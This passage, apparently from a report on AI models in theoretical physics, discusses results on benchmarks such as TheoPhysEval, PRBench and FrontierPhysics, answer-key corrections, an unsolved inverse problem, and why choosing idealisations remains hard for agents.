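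One problem asks for the Page time, a turning point in how a black hole releases information, in four-dimensional spacetime. A published paper contains a similar calculation for five dimensions. The solver has to rework the equations for four dimensions and then solve them numerically, taking special care at the end points, where the equations break down. One of the paper's authors took about a day to solve it. GPT-6 Astra and Opus 5.5 solved it with and without web access. Gemini and GLM, when given web access, used the five-dimensional formulas unchanged.

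Opus 5.5 made a similar mistake on a problem about particles drifting around two vortices. It used the starting conditions from a related paper instead of the different ones in the prompt. It solved the problem without web access, so being able to look up the literature hurt its performance here. GPT-6 Astra, by contrast, failed more problems without web access, including two that it wrongly declared impossible.

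*I spoke to seven physics experts grappling with the AI revolution* (Kagan-Kans, 2026) describes how GPT-6 Astra reached its score of 49. The model at first appeared to have solved nearly 90 per cent of the problems. The organisers showed it the human solutions to the rest and asked where it had gone wrong. Its response attributed the errors to the human solutions. The contributors rechecked their work and found subtle mistakes, and their corrected answers matched the model's. A score of nearly 90 per cent means about 44 right, so about five human solutions must have been corrected in this way.

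As in the Yale audit, the recheck covered only the cases where the model and the answer key disagreed, so it could raise the score but not lower it. The bias is probably small, because a wrong answer would have gone unnoticed only if the model and the expert had separately arrived at the same wrong digits. The single run per agent is a bigger limitation. With 49 successes in 50, GPT-6 Astra's true success rate on problems like these could be as low as about 89 per cent.

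### The problem that no agent solved

GPT-6 Astra's one failure with web access, which the other agents shared, was a problem posed backwards. The prompt showed a curve and asked for an equation that would produce it. The equation had to be a differential equation, which ties a quantity to its rate of change, with at most five terms and round numbers as coefficients. The contributor's answer was

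*f*′(*t*) = D^(1/5) *f*(*t*) − 5 D^(1/3) *f*(*t*) + 500 *f*(*t* − 1) + 550

The symbols D^(1/5) and D^(1/3) stand for fractional derivatives, which extend the idea of a rate of change to orders between 0 and 1. The term *f*(*t* − 1) makes the rate depend on the value of *f* one time unit earlier. Few physicists would think of either when asked for a differential equation. The starting values also hide part of the answer, because the function equals −1.1 before time 0. During the first time unit, the last two terms therefore add up to 500 × (−1.1) + 550 = 0 and don't affect the curve.

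Chandra and colleagues admit that the problem plays on the words of the prompt and may look unfair, and they would have accepted any equation that fitted the curve well. They kept it because researchers sometimes have to drop an assumption to make sense of their data. In a separate chat, GPT-6 Astra guessed that the equation needed fractional derivatives and a delay, but it did not search thoroughly enough for the coefficients. Models also did worse at finding hidden laws in simulated worlds than on calculations, but this unusual problem is the only one in the set that resembles that task, so it is weak evidence of the same pattern.

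### Choosing what to calculate

In *TheoPhysEval*, a person decides what to calculate before the agents start. For example, one contributor first sent in a general question about how fast axions, hypothetical particles that may make up dark matter, turn into photons inside a solid. So that a program could check the answer, the organisers specified the axion masses and a solid that responds at a single frequency, although a real solid responds over a range. The prompt included this simplified solid, so the agents did not have to think of it.

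In *Is Physics Dead?* (2026), John Sous, one of the Yale auditors, says that deciding which calculations matter is usually the hardest part of physics. His examples are idealisations, simplified versions of a problem that keep little besides its essential features. The fractional quantum Hall effect arises from electrons that repel one another, far too many to simulate. In 1983 Robert Laughlin guessed a formula for their collective state, using its symmetry and the way it had to behave in limiting cases. The guess was right and won him a Nobel Prize. Kenneth Wilson and Michael Fisher studied how materials change phase in three dimensions by solving the problem in 4 − ε dimensions, slightly fewer than four, where it is easier, and then setting ε to 1.

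No benchmark question looks like that, because whoever writes a question with a definite answer has to specify what to include and leave out, which is most of the idealising. Sous finds that models in a long project drift, make inconsistent choices, forget what they have established and often struggle to see the next useful step. Chandra and colleagues report much the same from their own work. In their experience, agents are seldom good at replacing a problem that is too hard with a simpler one that is just as interesting, as a good physicist would. When asked to propose new problems, the agents dwell on details that people find dull. Chandra and colleagues say that these are impressions they can't quantify, and that others may have found differently.

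Some firmer evidence comes from *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, an audit in which teams of GPT-based agents worked on several open problems in theoretical physics, using methods that had succeeded on open conjectures in mathematics. By September 2026 the agents had fully solved none of the problems and had made much less progress than in mathematics. The audit doesn't name the problems, so it is hard to tell whether the agents struggled because the problems involved physics or just because they were difficult.

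Reproducing a published result falls between solving a set problem and doing original research. *PRBench* (2026), to which more than 20 research groups at Peking University contributed, consists of 30 papers from 11 areas of physics whose main results come from computation. Each paper supplies the question and the idealisation, but an agent must work out how to turn the description into a program that reproduces the numbers. An expert reproduces each paper's results first, which guards against the faulty answer keys that the Yale reviewers found elsewhere.

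Testing the whole research process is harder because there is no answer key. Raju told Kagan-Kans that there would be no second version of *TheoPhysEval*, since well-defined calculations have reached a ceiling, and asking about open research is "not an evaluation". *FrontierPhysics* (2026), published in November, tries to solve this problem with 56 tasks that 42 physicists based on their own completed research. The agent reads the literature, plans the work, carries it out and writes a paper. It passes only if a program verifies its results and its work meets a list of requirements that experts wrote.

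None of the 26 configurations of 22 models passed more than 46 of 168 attempts, or 27 per cent. The researchers read the agents' work and attributed most of the best agents' failures to loose reasoning and a lack of expert intuition. Gaps in knowledge and mistakes in carrying out the work mattered less. This fits what Sous and Chandra's group describe, but a task that long can go wrong in many places and fails if a single requirement is unmet, so the pass rate can't show how often an agent chose the wrong thing to calculate. A cleaner comparison would give agents the same research question twice, once as the physicist first met it and once with the idealisation supplied.

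The position may not last. Leading models solved about 60 per cent of Raju's problems in the preliminary results he showed in September, according to Kagan-Kans, and GPT-6 Astra had solved nearly all of them by the time the set was complete. At a physics conference in Denver in March, Matthew Schwartz of Harvard showed a slide predicting that "AI will keep getting better and better at physics. We will not" (photographed by Chua, 2026, in *Is 'vibe physics' the future?*).
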